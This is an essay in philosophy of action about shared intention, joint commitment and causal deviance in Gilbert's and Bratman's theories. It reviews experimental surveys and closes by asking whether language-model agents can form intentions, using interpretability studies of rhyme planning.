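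The concurrence criterion is that nobody can change or cancel a shared intention alone, or release themselves from it, unless the parties have a special understanding, such as that they will walk together only for as long as it suits them both. For example, Queenie and Rom are walking along a road to do some shopping in town. Halfway there, Queenie announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, and he would react differently if she asked whether he minded. Gilbert argues that no set of personal intentions could explain Rom's reaction, because anyone can drop a personal intention just by changing their mind.

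The obligation criterion is that each party owes it to the others to act in line with the shared intention. When Queenie slows down earlier in the walk, Rom asks her to hurry up, and she says "Sorry!" By apologising, she accepts that he has the standing, or authority, to complain. Gilbert explains this standing with Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand an action from someone is to demand it as in some sense one's own. Rom helped to create the commitment that Queenie is neglecting, so he can call her to account. If a rebuke would make her seriously ill, he should keep quiet, but he would still have the standing to rebuke her.

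### Breach and the borrowed password

Gilbert does not apply her account to causal chains that run through a second agent, but we can work out what it implies. Bratman's conditions led us to ask whether the notice came down by the kind of route Mara and Theo intended, whereas Gilbert's account leads us to ask whether each of them did what they were jointly committed to doing. If Theo's route was unwelcome, he may have breached the commitment and owe Mara an explanation, even if luck played no part in the result.

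In version 1, where the two agree on a plan and follow it, they took the notice down together on both theories. The theories differ if Theo privately decides during the night not to bother, then takes the notice down because Mara's message reminds him that he owes it to her. On Bratman's account, the shared intention lapsed overnight, and the two had to form a new one. On Gilbert's, it never lapsed, so if Mara had told the owner at midnight, "We intend to take the notice down," she would have been right. Theo's reason for acting in the morning also fits the definition of acting together in Gilbert's 2021 lecture. Each person must act in light of the joint commitment and in order to promote its fulfilment, but the goal need not be anyone's personal goal.

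Version 3 needs another detail before Gilbert's account applies. Theo reads Mara's message and wants the notice gone, but wanting the same thing wasn't enough for Jack and Sue. If he replies, "Yes, let's get rid of it," before logging in with his colleague's password, he and Mara are jointly committed.

On Bratman's account, Theo and Mara had no shared intention if Theo kept quiet because he guessed that she would object. Gilbert can say that Theo's scheming leaves the joint commitment in place. He acted because of the commitment and to fulfil it, so he and Mara took the notice down together, though she can object to how he did his part. She can demand that he log out and tell the colleague what he did, and he can't defend himself by pointing out that the notice is gone.

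Whether using the password was a breach depends on what they were jointly committed to. A limit that Mara kept entirely to herself can't have been part of their commitment, because joint commitments arise from what people openly express, though for Bratman such a limit could still make their subplans clash. On Gilbert's account, the limit could be part of the commitment without being spoken. She expects social conventions to fill in much of what people leave unsaid, and most offices have a convention against using other people's logins.

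She also allows one person to decide for both. If a wife tells her husband "You decide where we go" and he agrees, his choice can commit them both. Mara could have left the means to Theo in the same way, but his choice would bind her only within the limits they had both accepted, and those probably did not include using a colleague's password. If he had proposed using it, Mara would have been committed only to not rejecting his proposal capriciously, and she had a good reason to reject it.

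Breach can't fully replace deviance. If a server crash removes the notice before Theo has typed anything, nobody has breached anything, but he and Mara haven't taken it down either. Gilbert's account is more useful for cases like version 3, in which two people clearly achieved something together and one of them still has something to answer for.

### Does acting together create the obligation?

Bratman agrees that people who share an intention usually have obligations to each other. He thinks these are ordinary moral obligations, which arise because people make promises or lead others to rely on them, and that people can share an intention without having such obligations. He offers his duet singers, who each announce that they have no obligations, as an example. Gilbert replies that the singers have made a side agreement to behave as if they had no obligations to each other, so the example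 doesn't show that they would have none without that agreement. She adds that reliance doesn't explain Rom's complaint, because he can justify it just by saying that they are on their way to the shops, without showing that he has relied on Queenie.

Bratman also rejects Gilbert's verdict on the hikers. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, quote his reply that once Ned has changed his mind, he and Olive no longer share the intention. Bratman thinks an intention should help to explain what people go on to do. Two hikers who have each secretly decided to turn back will stop coordinating, and calling the top of the hill their shared goal doesn't help to explain that. They may owe each other an explanation, but for Bratman that obligation doesn't mean they share an intention.

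Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, make a similar point. In their example, a wartime government recruits volunteers to build a bridge, and they openly agree to build it. Each is secretly a conscientious objector who loses equipment or mixes the concrete wrongly, and the bridge is never finished. It seems obvious that they don't share an intention to build it. Gilbert could reply that they were never personally ready to commit themselves, but Kopec and Miller then suppose that the volunteers were sincere at first and turned against the war later. That version is hard for Gilbert to answer, because her disjunction criterion allows a shared intention to outlast everyone's willingness to act on it.

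Kopec and Miller's example of a shared intention without a joint commitment is less convincing. A shop manager offers two strangers a $500 gift certificate each if they collect the ingredients for an ice cream sundae within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before they can talk, so they sprint to opposite sides of the shop, each glancing back to check that the other is doing the same. Kopec and Miller say that neither could justifiably rebuke the other for wandering off, since neither agreed to anything. But Gilbert thinks two people can jointly commit themselves to a trip to London with little more than a glance, so she could say the strangers jointly committed themselves to collecting the ingredients as they ran.

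Gilbert thinks that even coerced and immoral agreements create obligations. Suppose a man threatens to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with him tomorrow, and you sincerely agree. Bratman thinks the man isn't entitled to your turning up. Gilbert says you owe him the game, though you may be justified in staying at home, and he may not be justified in complaining. She also thinks two people who jointly commit themselves to something evil owe each other their parts in it, even though neither ought to go ahead. She can say this because she doesn't count these obligations as moral requirements. They consist in each party's standing to make demands of the other.

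This is easier to accept for willing wrongdoers than for the tennis player. A burglar whose accomplice drives off early would naturally feel betrayed by him in particular. The man with the explosives obtained his co-author by force, and it is much less natural to think that this gives him any standing.

### What a joint commitment is

Critics also complain that Gilbert leaves joint commitment unexplained. If people create a joint commitment by expressing their readiness to be jointly committed, the explanation relies on the notion it is meant to explain. The lecture notes *Are There Joint Commitments?* quote her as saying that "this is pretty much the whole story" about how a basic joint commitment arises.

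The notes argue that Gilbert hasn't shown that joint commitments exist. Several people can express readiness to lift a table without lifting it, and a person can similarly be ready to make a commitment, and say so, without ever making it. When one person suggests meeting at six and another says "Sure", perhaps each has only made a personal commitment to the other. The notes do allow that a joint commitment might be something that can't be broken down into personal ones, just as several people ambling side by side through an airport can block your way even if no one of them does so individually.

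Smith defends Gilbert by comparing joint commitments with promises. Nobody asks what the state of having promised consists of beyond the fact that someone made a promise and has neither kept it nor been released from it. Gilbert can likewise say how a joint commitment arises, for example through an agreement. Smith therefore thinks Bratman is unfair to call joint commitment "primitive" and "unanalyzable".

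The comparison makes joint commitments less mysterious, but Gilbert also explains agreements as joint commitments to a plan. Agreements can therefore help us find joint commitments, but they don't establish that these are more than pairs of personal commitments. A pair of promises would also explain why neither person can back out alone. Gilbert's best reason for thinking that something more is needed is that people can apparently become obligated to each other to do their parts without having promised anything, as Jack and Sue do.

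### Asking other people

Gilbert says that people who share an intention understand what they owe each other, and understand that they owe it because they share the intention. This is a claim about how people think, so surveys can test it.

In *Normativity in joint action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar asked 153 American adults about a driver whose car has broken down. Each participant read one of three stories, in which a passer-by walks past, helps push the car for a few seconds, or says "Here, let me help" and pushes for many minutes. In both helping stories, he then leaves without a word. Participants rated, from 0 to 6, whether he should tell the driver that he is leaving. The median rating was 0 if he had walked past, 4 if he had helped briefly and 3.5 if he had helped for longer. Ratings of whether he was obliged to help at all did not differ significantly between the stories. Participants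 seemed to think he owed the driver something only once he had joined in, which supports Gilbert.

Gilbert, however, thinks Queenie must get Rom's agreement to stop, not just give him notice. In *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) tested this with 214 American adults, using four stories about two people walking along a street until one leaves. Participants rated how far the two were acting together and whether the one leaving had to ask permission.

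| What the story shows | Acting together (median, 0–6) | Has to seek permission (median, 0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of walking together | 1 | 0 |
| Slight signs | 2.5 | 0 |
| Strong signs | 4 | 1 |
| An exchange of promises | 4 | 3 |

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that the duty to seek permission comes from promising, not from acting together. The result is suggestive, but the difference in permission ratings between strong signs and promises fell short of statistical significance. Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, also found a problem with the wording of the questions, which Michael and Butterfill summarise. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar asked whether people "should" give notice but whether they "have to" seek permission, and someone can think that people should vote in local elections without thinking that they have to.

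Michael and Butterfill tested Gilbert's own examples in three preregistered experiments. In the first, 92 people each read one of three stories. In one story, Ned and Olive are hiking to the top of the hill. In another, they set out to do so, but each has secretly decided to turn back halfway. In the third, Olive is hiking alone and happens to meet Ned. In every story, Olive tells Pam, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill," and participants rated on a five-point scale whether this was accurate. Gilbert's theory implies that the secret decisions make no difference to whether it is accurate. The average rating was 4.56 for the ordinary hike but 2.43 for the hike with secret decisions, no higher than the 2.86 for the story with no joint plan. The secret decisions also lowered ratings of whether the two had a commitment, from 4.08 to 2.43. Ratings of obligation hardly varied between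 the stories.

A second experiment, with 91 people, replaced Olive's words with "We will walk to the top of the hill" and got similar results. The third, with 63 people, was more favorable to Gilbert's account. In it, two tennis players have planned a five-set match, and one tells a friend that they are playing five sets. Ratings of this statement did not fall significantly when both players had secretly decided to stop after two sets (3.88 against 3.47), though ratings of their commitment did (3.70 against 2.83).

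These results count against Gilbert's claim about what people understand, but not conclusively. Olive knows that she is going to turn back, so some participants may have rated her answer lower because they thought it was insincere. Michael and Butterfill note that people may not use "commitment" and "obligation" in Gilbert's sense. They also note that both hikers had changed their minds, so Gilbert could still be right that one hiker can't cancel the plan alone. Michael and Butterfill doubt that intuitions, however carefully collected, can settle what joint action is.

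So far, the surveys support a duty to tell the other person more strongly than a duty to get their consent. They concern people who leave a joint action, so applying them to someone who stays and chooses a questionable means is an extrapolation. If the same pattern held in that case, most people would fault Theo for not telling Mara about the password, and fewer would say he needed her permission to use it.

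## Deviance within joint action

Two people can share an intention and still get what they intended by luck. This happened when Mara's message merely woke Theo, who forgot their agreement and deleted the site in anger. Theo had stopped acting on the plan. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when neither person abandons the plan and the result occurs when they planned.

### Two climbers faint

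Mattei (2025), in *Joint Guidance*, imagines two rock climbers, Alice and Bob, at the top of a cliff. They wear linked harnesses and have agreed to lean back and start down together on the count of three. They have practised this because it is safe only if they start at the same moment. The drop terrifies them both. Alice counts, and at "three" they both briefly faint. Their bodies slump backwards into the correct position, the harnesses engage, and they descend in perfect time, as planned.

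Mattei adapts the case from Harry Frankfurt's story of a man at a party who means to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery, but is so anxious at the thought that his hand trembles and the drink spills. Like Davidson's unnerved climber, he doesn't do what he intended, even though his intention caused it to happen. The same is true of Alice and Bob. They share an intention on both Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts, and it helped cause their descent by bringing them to the edge and frightening them. If a joint action were whatever a shared intention causes, they would have climbed down together, even though neither of them was in control of what was happening.

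Mattei concludes that people who act together must also guide what they are doing while they do it. In his view, the capacity for this "joint guidance" has two parts. One is task co-representation, in which each person keeps track of both people's tasks within a single plan. When two people carry a table, for example, each follows the other's grip and pace as well as their own. Mattei's evidence includes a two-person version of a well-known reaction-time experiment. In the standard version, one person presses a left key for red and a right key for green, and responds more slowly when the colour appears on the opposite side of the screen from its key, even though the position is irrelevant to the task. *Joint Guidance* reports that Natalie Sebanz and colleagues found a similar delay when two people divided the task and each responded to only one colour. Each person seemed to be keeping the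 other's half of the task in mind.

Competitors also track each other's tasks, so Mattei adds a second part, the sense of commitment. This is a person's sense that someone else is relying on them to do something, which motivates them to do it. It can arise without any agreement, and it differs from joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, which binds people whatever they feel.

Mattei thinks both parts failed when the climbers fainted. Their plan was to lean back deliberately, so slumping did not follow the plan. He adds that fainting interrupted their sense of commitment. This second point is weaker, because people don't usually lose their commitments when they lose consciousness. Someone who nods off on the train to a meeting is still committed to attending it. The first point is sound, but it applies equally to each climber alone.

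### One failure or two

A critic could therefore say that the case involves two ordinary failures of individual control. Alice didn't lean back and neither did Bob, so we don't need a special capacity for joint guidance to explain why they didn't do it together. Mattei replies that standard theories are "silent" on how a shared intention sustains what people do as they do it, so they can't be used to determine whether both climbers had to stay in control or only one. A theory could require each person's contribution to be an action, but he says no existing theory does. He also thinks the requirement may be unrealistic, since on Gilbert's account a party to a shared intention may have no personal intention to do their part.

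This is unfair to Bratman, who presupposes that each person's actions follow from their intentions in the right way. His responsiveness condition states only what joint action needs in addition. On his account, both climbers had to stay in control, and neither did. Gilbert's account also excludes the case, because she requires each person to act in light of the joint commitment, which an unconscious person cannot do. Her hiker Ned has no personal intention to reach the top, but he still walks deliberately. Mattei himself seems to accept that each person must be in control, since he says later in *Joint Guidance* that every bodily movement belonging to a joint activity is already under the control of the person who makes it.

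Bratman's responsiveness condition doesn't exclude the climbers by itself, even though people who have fainted don't respond to anything. Ludwig points to Bratman's own example of synchronised diving, in which people act together without adjusting to each other. Two divers who jump on "three" can't adjust once they are in the air. Before they fainted, the climbers were just as responsive as the divers were before they jumped. The difference is that each diver jumps on purpose. Bratman's presupposition about individual action therefore excludes the climbers, and the critic is right about this case.

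A small change to the story produces a failure that a loss of individual control doesn't explain. Suppose that neither climber faints, but the wind drowns out Alice's voice. Bob hears someone on a nearby ledge counting, mistakes the voice for hers, and leans back on the stranger's "three". Alice says "three" at the same instant. Both climbers control their own movements and act on their shared intention, but they start together only by luck.

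Mattei is therefore right that joint control is more than two people each controlling their own movements. But Bratman's responsiveness condition already covers this case, because Bob was responding to a stranger.

Mattei's main contribution is thus an account of the psychology that lets people meet conditions like Bratman's. Psychologists have complained that theories of shared intention leave this psychology largely unexplained. Mattei's account may also apply to creatures that could not form the elaborate intentions Bratman describes. *Joint Guidance* cites evidence of co-representation in young children and even marmosets.

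### An accident that their work set off

The fainting climbers are a case of basic deviance. In a non-basic case, things go wrong only after the parties have acted. Suppose that Mara and Theo carry out the agreement they made the evening before. Theo opens the website's editor, finds the notice on two pages and tells Mara. He deletes both copies while she reloads the pages to check, but his changes never save. His attempts to save and her reloading together trigger a fault in the server, which replaces the site with a copy made last month, before anyone had posted the notice, so the notice is gone by nine.

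Mara and Theo controlled their own actions throughout. Each knew what the other was doing, felt committed to the task and adjusted to the other in pursuit of their goal. Their joint effort caused the notice's removal, but they did not remove it intentionally, just as Davidson's gunman did not intentionally kill the victim whom the pigs trampled. The same saving and reloading would have removed the notice if they had been trying to correct a spelling mistake.

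Bratman requires the parties to intend that the result come about by way of their subplans. Theo planned for the notice to disappear because he deleted it, but it disappeared for another reason. Bratman's account can exclude this case only if "by way of" means more than "as an effect of". The phrase then has to serve the same function as "in the right way" in the causal theory of individual action, and Bratman's theory of shared intention doesn't explain it further.

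A solution that works for one person may also work for two. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, proposes one that asks what would happen if the agent's situation were repeated many times with realistic variations. Slightly simplified, he says that an agent's behaviour in carrying out a plan is non-deviantly caused when it meets three conditions:

- The plan is among the causes of the behaviour.
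- The behaviour matches the plan about as well as the agent's behaviour normally would across those variations.
- The causal route that the behaviour actually took would lead to that degree of success often enough.

Shepherd writes about a single agent, but we can apply his conditions to Mara and Theo by treating what they do together as the behaviour. If we replayed their morning a hundred times, deleting the notice and saving the page would usually work, but crashing the server usually wouldn't, because the crash might restore a copy that still contained the notice or leave no site at all. Their success was therefore deviant, and so was the fainting climbers' descent, since two people would rarely faint at the same instant and both fall the right way.

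This test also implies that a route isn't deviant merely because it is unexpected. If Theo's changes wouldn't save and he phoned the hosting company, which removed the notice, he would have used a method that usually works. The same may be true of logging in with a colleague's password. If so, Mara can't object that he succeeded by luck, only that what he did doesn't match the plan.

When the server crashes, Mara and Theo have still acted together, because they tried to remove the notice. One could even say that they removed it unintentionally, since their work made it disappear. Deviance can therefore still occur when the case is read as joint action. It can also occur in one more place, because two people's contributions can fit together by luck, as they did when Bob followed the wrong count.

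### The patient and the neurophysiologist by agreement

Suppose Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who stimulates a patient's nerves to produce the movements the patient intends, does so by agreement. An injury has cut the nerves to the patient's arm, and they both want the arm to go up. The patient will decide when to try to raise it, and the neurophysiologist will detect the attempt and stimulate the nerves. Each intends that the arm go up by way of both their intentions. The neurophysiologist will pause if the patient gets tired, and the patient will wait if the equipment needs adjusting. Neither would continue without the other, and they have discussed all of this. The patient tries, the neurophysiologist responds, and the arm goes up.

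This appears to meet all of Bratman's conditions, and the two have also made the open agreement that Gilbert looks for. The main difficulty is saying what the patient contributes, because Bratman presupposes that each party contributes an intentional action of their own. We can't count raising the arm as the patient's contribution, since whether he raises it is what we are trying to find out. His contribution has to be deciding on the moment and trying.

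If deciding and trying aren't things that a person does, the neurophysiologist is merely acting on the patient's behalf. That view of action seems too strict, since the patient can choose his moment well or badly and can refuse to try at all. Mattei might object for a different reason. He denies in a footnote to *Joint Guidance* that joint action can be purely "covert", because the parties must be able to observe and respond to each other. But the neurophysiologist's instruments make the patient's attempts observable, and both of them can see the arm. So there is a good case that they raised the arm together.

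It is less plausible that raising the arm was also the patient's own basic action. A basic action is one that a person performs without using another action as a means, as people ordinarily raise their arms. One could argue that the action was basic because the patient now intends the causal chain to pass through the neurophysiologist's decision, so this part of the chain no longer departs from his plan.

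But planning for someone else to make a decision doesn't make the decision one's own. If a patient asks a physiotherapist to lift his stiff arm and she does, everything goes as he planned, but she is the one who lifts it. The agreement also leaves the connection between the patient's brain and his arm unchanged. If the neurophysiologist breaks his word, the arm stays down however hard the patient tries. The assistant who holds a patient's wires together could also let go, but while he holds on he has no further decision to make, whereas the neurophysiologist has to act each time the arm is to move.

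In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Aguilar says that when the neurophysiologist passes signals about the movement back to the patient, the two can be seen as subsystems of a larger agential system. He uses this to criticise Bishop's feedback condition, but it also suggests that the action might belong to the pair. If the pair were a single agent, the neurophysiologist's work would be part of how that agent moves its arm, so raising the arm might even be a basic action of the pair, though still not of the patient.

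Bratman would accept part of this suggestion. He allows that people acting together can form a "causal agent" in the sense that their organised activity has effects, but he doubts that such a group normally has intentions of its own. A subject with intentions needs a reasonably coherent set of other attitudes, and people who act together often share very few. The patient and the neurophysiologist may share only a plan to raise one arm. We can say that the two of them raised the arm without adding a third agent.

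Whose action something is and whether it came about in the right way are therefore separate questions, and the answer to the second depends on which intention we are considering. Suppose that, out of habit, the patient also intended to raise his arm by himself. The arm's rising would match that intention only deviantly, even though it fulfilled the shared intention exactly as both had planned. The variations of the story in the table show that the answer to either question can change while the other stays the same.

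| What happens | Who raises the arm? | Does it rise as the patient planned? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant holds the patient's wires together | The patient | Yes |
| The neurophysiologist stimulates the nerves as agreed | Both together | Yes |
| The neurophysiologist secretly uses a stronger current than they agreed | Both together, at least on Gilbert's account | No |
| A physiotherapist lifts the arm because the patient asked her to | The physiotherapist | Yes |
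| The request annoys the physiotherapist, who yanks the arm up to hurt him | The physiotherapist | No |

Calling something a joint action therefore doesn't settle whether it came about deviantly. The result also isn't deviant just because another person performed the action, since the plan may have been to get another person to perform it.

### How people judge deviant cases

Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, tested whether people separate such questions. They gave each of 310 online volunteers in the United States one of ten stories and analysed the 306 complete responses. In half the stories, Sam wants to upset his neighbour by shooting a vase the neighbour inherited from his grandmother. In the other half, Fred has to break a vase to win a game. Both are poor shots and miss, but the vase breaks anyway.

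The stories had five levels of deviance. At level 1, the bullet bounces off a rock and hits the vase. At level 2, it bounces off the rock into the tyre of a passing car. The car hits a post, which falls onto a tree and breaks off a branch that lands on the vase. Levels 3 and 4 add a rolling log, a mousetrap and a startled squirrel. The squirrel knocks the vase over at level 3, and a dog chasing the squirrel knocks it over at level 4. At level 5, a boy chases the squirrel, loses sight of it and throws the vase after it in frustration.

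Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame Sam deserved, or how much credit Fred deserved. They then rated how right it sounded to say that he "broke the vase" and that he "broke the vase intentionally". The average ratings were as follows.

| Level | Sam: blame | Sam: broke it | Sam: intentionally | Fred: credit | Fred: broke it | Fred: intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.87 | 5.77 | 5.71 | 3.93 | 4.87 | 4.30 |
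| 2 | 5.89 | 4.43 | 5.14 | 3.06 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 5.23 | 4.30 | 4.67 | 2.59 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 5.10 | 3.52 | 4.26 | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 4.73 | 2.53 | 2.80 | 2.55 | 1.72 | 1.93 |

Participants were more willing to say that Sam broke the vase, and did so intentionally, than to say the same of Fred. These differences were significant at the first four levels but not at the fifth. Sousa and colleagues think that people use two concepts of intentional action. One requires only that the result match what the person intended, while the other also requires that the person bring it about by the planned means. Sousa and colleagues suggest that blame draws attention to bad intentions and so makes people more likely to use the less demanding concept. Participants' explanations fit this idea. One wrote that Sam "intended to break the vase and succeeded", while another objected that Fred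 "didn't mean to break the vase with a ricochet".

The boy's involvement changed how participants judged Sam. Between levels 4 and 5, ratings of whether Sam broke the vase fell from 3.52 to 2.53, and ratings of whether he did so intentionally fell from 4.26 to 2.80. Both drops were significant, but blame fell only slightly, and that drop was not significant. Fred's ratings did not fall in the same way, perhaps because they were already low.

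Sousa and colleagues suspect that a second person's voluntary act can stop people from attributing a result to the first person. They note that they would need to introduce the boy earlier in the story to separate his effect from that of a long chain of accidents.

From level 2 onwards, participants on average found it more acceptable to say that Sam broke the vase intentionally than to say that he broke it, although strictly speaking he can't have broken it intentionally without breaking it. Some participants may have been answering a simpler question, whether Sam wanted the vase broken. If so, the ratings overstate how many people think that a deviant result can be an intentional action.

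The boy knows nothing of Sam's plan, so he is more like the assassin woken by a gunshot than like a colleague carrying out a request. If Sam had asked the boy to throw the vase, participants might well have judged that Sam intentionally got it broken, but the experiment did not include that story.

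## Whether AI systems have the intentions required

If Theo removes the notice in a temper, or while believing that he is starting a backup, he and Mara don't take it down together, because he never intended to take it down. The same applies to an AI agent in his place. If AI agents can't intend anything, they can't meet Bratman's conditions, even in version 1, where the agent carries out an approved plan exactly. On Gilbert's account, people can share an intention that none of them personally holds, so the question becomes whether an AI system can take on a joint commitment.

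### The work an intention does

On Bratman's planning theory, an intention has four functions: it settles what to do, prompts reasoning about means, rules out conflicting options and resists reconsideration. None of these obviously requires a brain or consciousness. Bratman had human planners in mind, but someone who accepts his account can ask whether a state inside a machine performs the same functions, and should allow that it may do so only partly.

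The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this approach in his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", which he explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Iwan Williams*. He compares states inside language models with five features of intentions. Two of them, commitment and planning, come largely from Bratman and cover the four jobs. The third is directive function, which sets intentions apart from beliefs. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief if they find the fridge empty, whereas someone who intends there to be beer in the fridge should go and buy some. The last two are that intentions can concern the distant future and can leave details open, as an intention to find a well-paid job does.

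It matters which part of an AI agent we examine. Its core is a language model, a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text may come to include a plan, notes and a record of steps already taken, so we can also examine the model together with these. Or we can examine the whole deployed system, which also includes the company's standing instructions, the tools, and the ordinary software that starts, checks and stops the model.

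*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning "implicit" when the plan lies in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. It calls planning "explicit" when the plan is part of the output. An agent could lack an intention in its activations and still have something like one in its output.

### Maps without plans

Philosophers have asked more often whether language models have beliefs than whether they have intentions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) considers beliefs, desires and intentions together. It divides the question into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

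They confidently conclude that language models have internal representations. They draw five conditions for representation from the main philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all five. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, help to cause its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have arisen through some process of selection. One of their examples is a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers then trained a "probe", a separate classifier that receives only the model's activations, to identify what was on each of the 64 squares. The probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

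Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires require dispositions to act as well as internal representations, such as a map of a game board. They look for these dispositions mainly in the chatbot that a company builds on a model, and ask whether its outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that they promote goals. They find the chatbot's behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They reject much more firmly the familiar objection that a system trained to predict words can only parrot them. Their position therefore removes one obstacle to attributing intentions to AI systems, but does not establish that these systems have any.

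### Working towards a rhyme

Some of the best evidence that models prepare for what they will later write comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a feature promoting the word "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, which suggests that the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed features of this kind, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the feature had influenced the middle of the line as well as its last word.

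Williams counts this as fairly strong evidence of planning. He explains on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that a feature for producing some rhyme seems to activate features for particular rhyming words, much as having a goal prompts a person to think of ways to achieve it. The experiment also suggests that the rabbit feature has a directive function, because the first line doesn't mention a rabbit, which makes it hard to read the feature as merely describing what the model has just processed.

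A few couplets from one closed model are limited evidence, so Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each of ten groups of rhyming words, they used 85 opening lines to construct an intervention and another 20 to test it.

To move a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", for example, the researchers took its average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result to the model's activations at a single token, either the last word of the opening line or the line break after it. The model then wrote the second line without further interference, fifty times for each opening line.

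Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, except for those that were weakest at rhyming. After an opening line ending with "a bird's wing", the model Gemma2 9B wrote, "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote, "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The last word alone wouldn't show that the model had been working towards it, so the researchers removed the opening line and the final word and had the model complete the second line again. Although nothing in the remaining text called for a rhyme, every model supplied a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the models returned to that rhyme at similar rates. The intermediate words had evidently set up the rhyme. Questions gave a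 comparable result. Steering a model from the answer "eye" to the answer "heart" at the question mark made it more likely to write "a" than "an" before the noun.

These results bear on one of the four jobs, fitting means to an end. The model's early state makes some word choices within the line more likely because of how the line will end. This is a modest case, since the means are only a handful of words. The steering may also have a simpler explanation. Changing the activations at the last word of a line may change how the model represents the line it has just processed, after which it rhymes in the usual way. Williams raises a similar doubt about states that arise while a model is still processing a prompt, which may describe the text more than they direct the output. The doubt is weaker for Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B because the researchers could also steer them at the line break, where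 there is no word whose representation could be changed.

Researchers can easily change a model's plans, but this doesn't show that the model has none, just as a surgeon's ability to rewrite Theo's plans overnight wouldn't show that he never had any.

### Rabbit or habit

Williams finds that current models differ most from human planners in commitment. A person can want to spend the same fortnight in Denmark and in Thailand but can't sensibly intend both. At the end of the carrot line, the model's features for "habit" and "grab it" are active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them seem to affect what follows. The model computes probabilities for several last words, and a separate step uses those probabilities to draw one at random, so the same prompt may lead to "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on a few. Williams concludes that the features bias the outcome but don't determine it.

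Velleman's scholar is in a similar position when she aims at both a fellowship and a professorship and lets the institutions decide. In the model's case, a random draw decides instead.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people also often have a Plan B, and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B available. For example, someone who means to fly might set off early enough to catch the train if the airport closes. The continued influence of "habit" therefore doesn't prove that the model isn't committed to "rabbit".

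This is a good reply to the finding that rival features are active together, but it doesn't address the draw. A fallback plan is normally used only if something goes wrong with the first plan, whereas "habit" can be selected when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit". Similarly, a traveller who drew lots at the station and boarded whatever came up would not have intended beforehand to fly.

A better reply is that once software has drawn a token and added it to the text, the model processes that token at every later step, and the rest of the text has to make sense with it in place. This hardly matters for the last word of a couplet, because nothing follows it, but it matters a great deal for a sentence like "I will delete the notice and leave the rest of the site alone". The model may have been as undecided as Velleman's scholar before that sentence was written, but afterwards it processes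 the plan whenever it computes another step. If anything settles what an AI agent will do, it is probably the model together with its written plan, and no feature inside the model needs to settle it alone.

### Drawing lots and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would not accept that a sentence produced in this way records a decision. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can undertake commitments. Such an agent must regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must have "intrinsic intentionality", meaning they are about something for the agent itself and not just for observers. A thermometer that reads 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models, and that drawing their outputs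 at random makes the outputs more varied but doesn't give them an author.

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but people also pick arbitrarily. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup takes one for no reason, and from then on intends to buy that one. This is an intention because of what the shopper does next, such as walking to the till with the tin and leaving the other on the shelf. Language models also don't need randomness, since, as Keshet notes, an operator can have the software take the most probable token every time. He would hardly say that the model then starts making choices, so his case must rest on intrinsic intentionality.

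The natural response comes from functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet answers that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. This is a fair point against anyone who looks only at inputs and outputs, but functionalists can also appeal to what happens in between, and the rhyming experiments show some of the relevant organisation there. The experiments don't show that a rhyme means anything to the model, so they won't persuade someone who thinks that all intentions require intrinsic intentionality. But the four jobs can be described without it, and Keshet's target is moral responsibility, which requires more than planning does. A six-year-old, for example, can make plans some years before anyone holds him fully responsible for his actions.

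Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict existing text and that sampling plays no part until people use them. This fits the first phase of training. In the later phase that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, people or other AI systems rate responses sampled from the model, and developers adjust the model to make highly rated ones more likely.

How a model was trained matters for whether its states have a directive function. On one common view, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts persisted through evolution by pumping it. In a model that has only ever predicted other people's text, a state that makes the word "rabbit" more likely may be a by-product of good prediction. If developers have also trained the model on the results of its own outputs, they may have selected some of its states for their effects. Williams therefore allows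 that some models may have states with a directive function in this fuller sense while others lack them.

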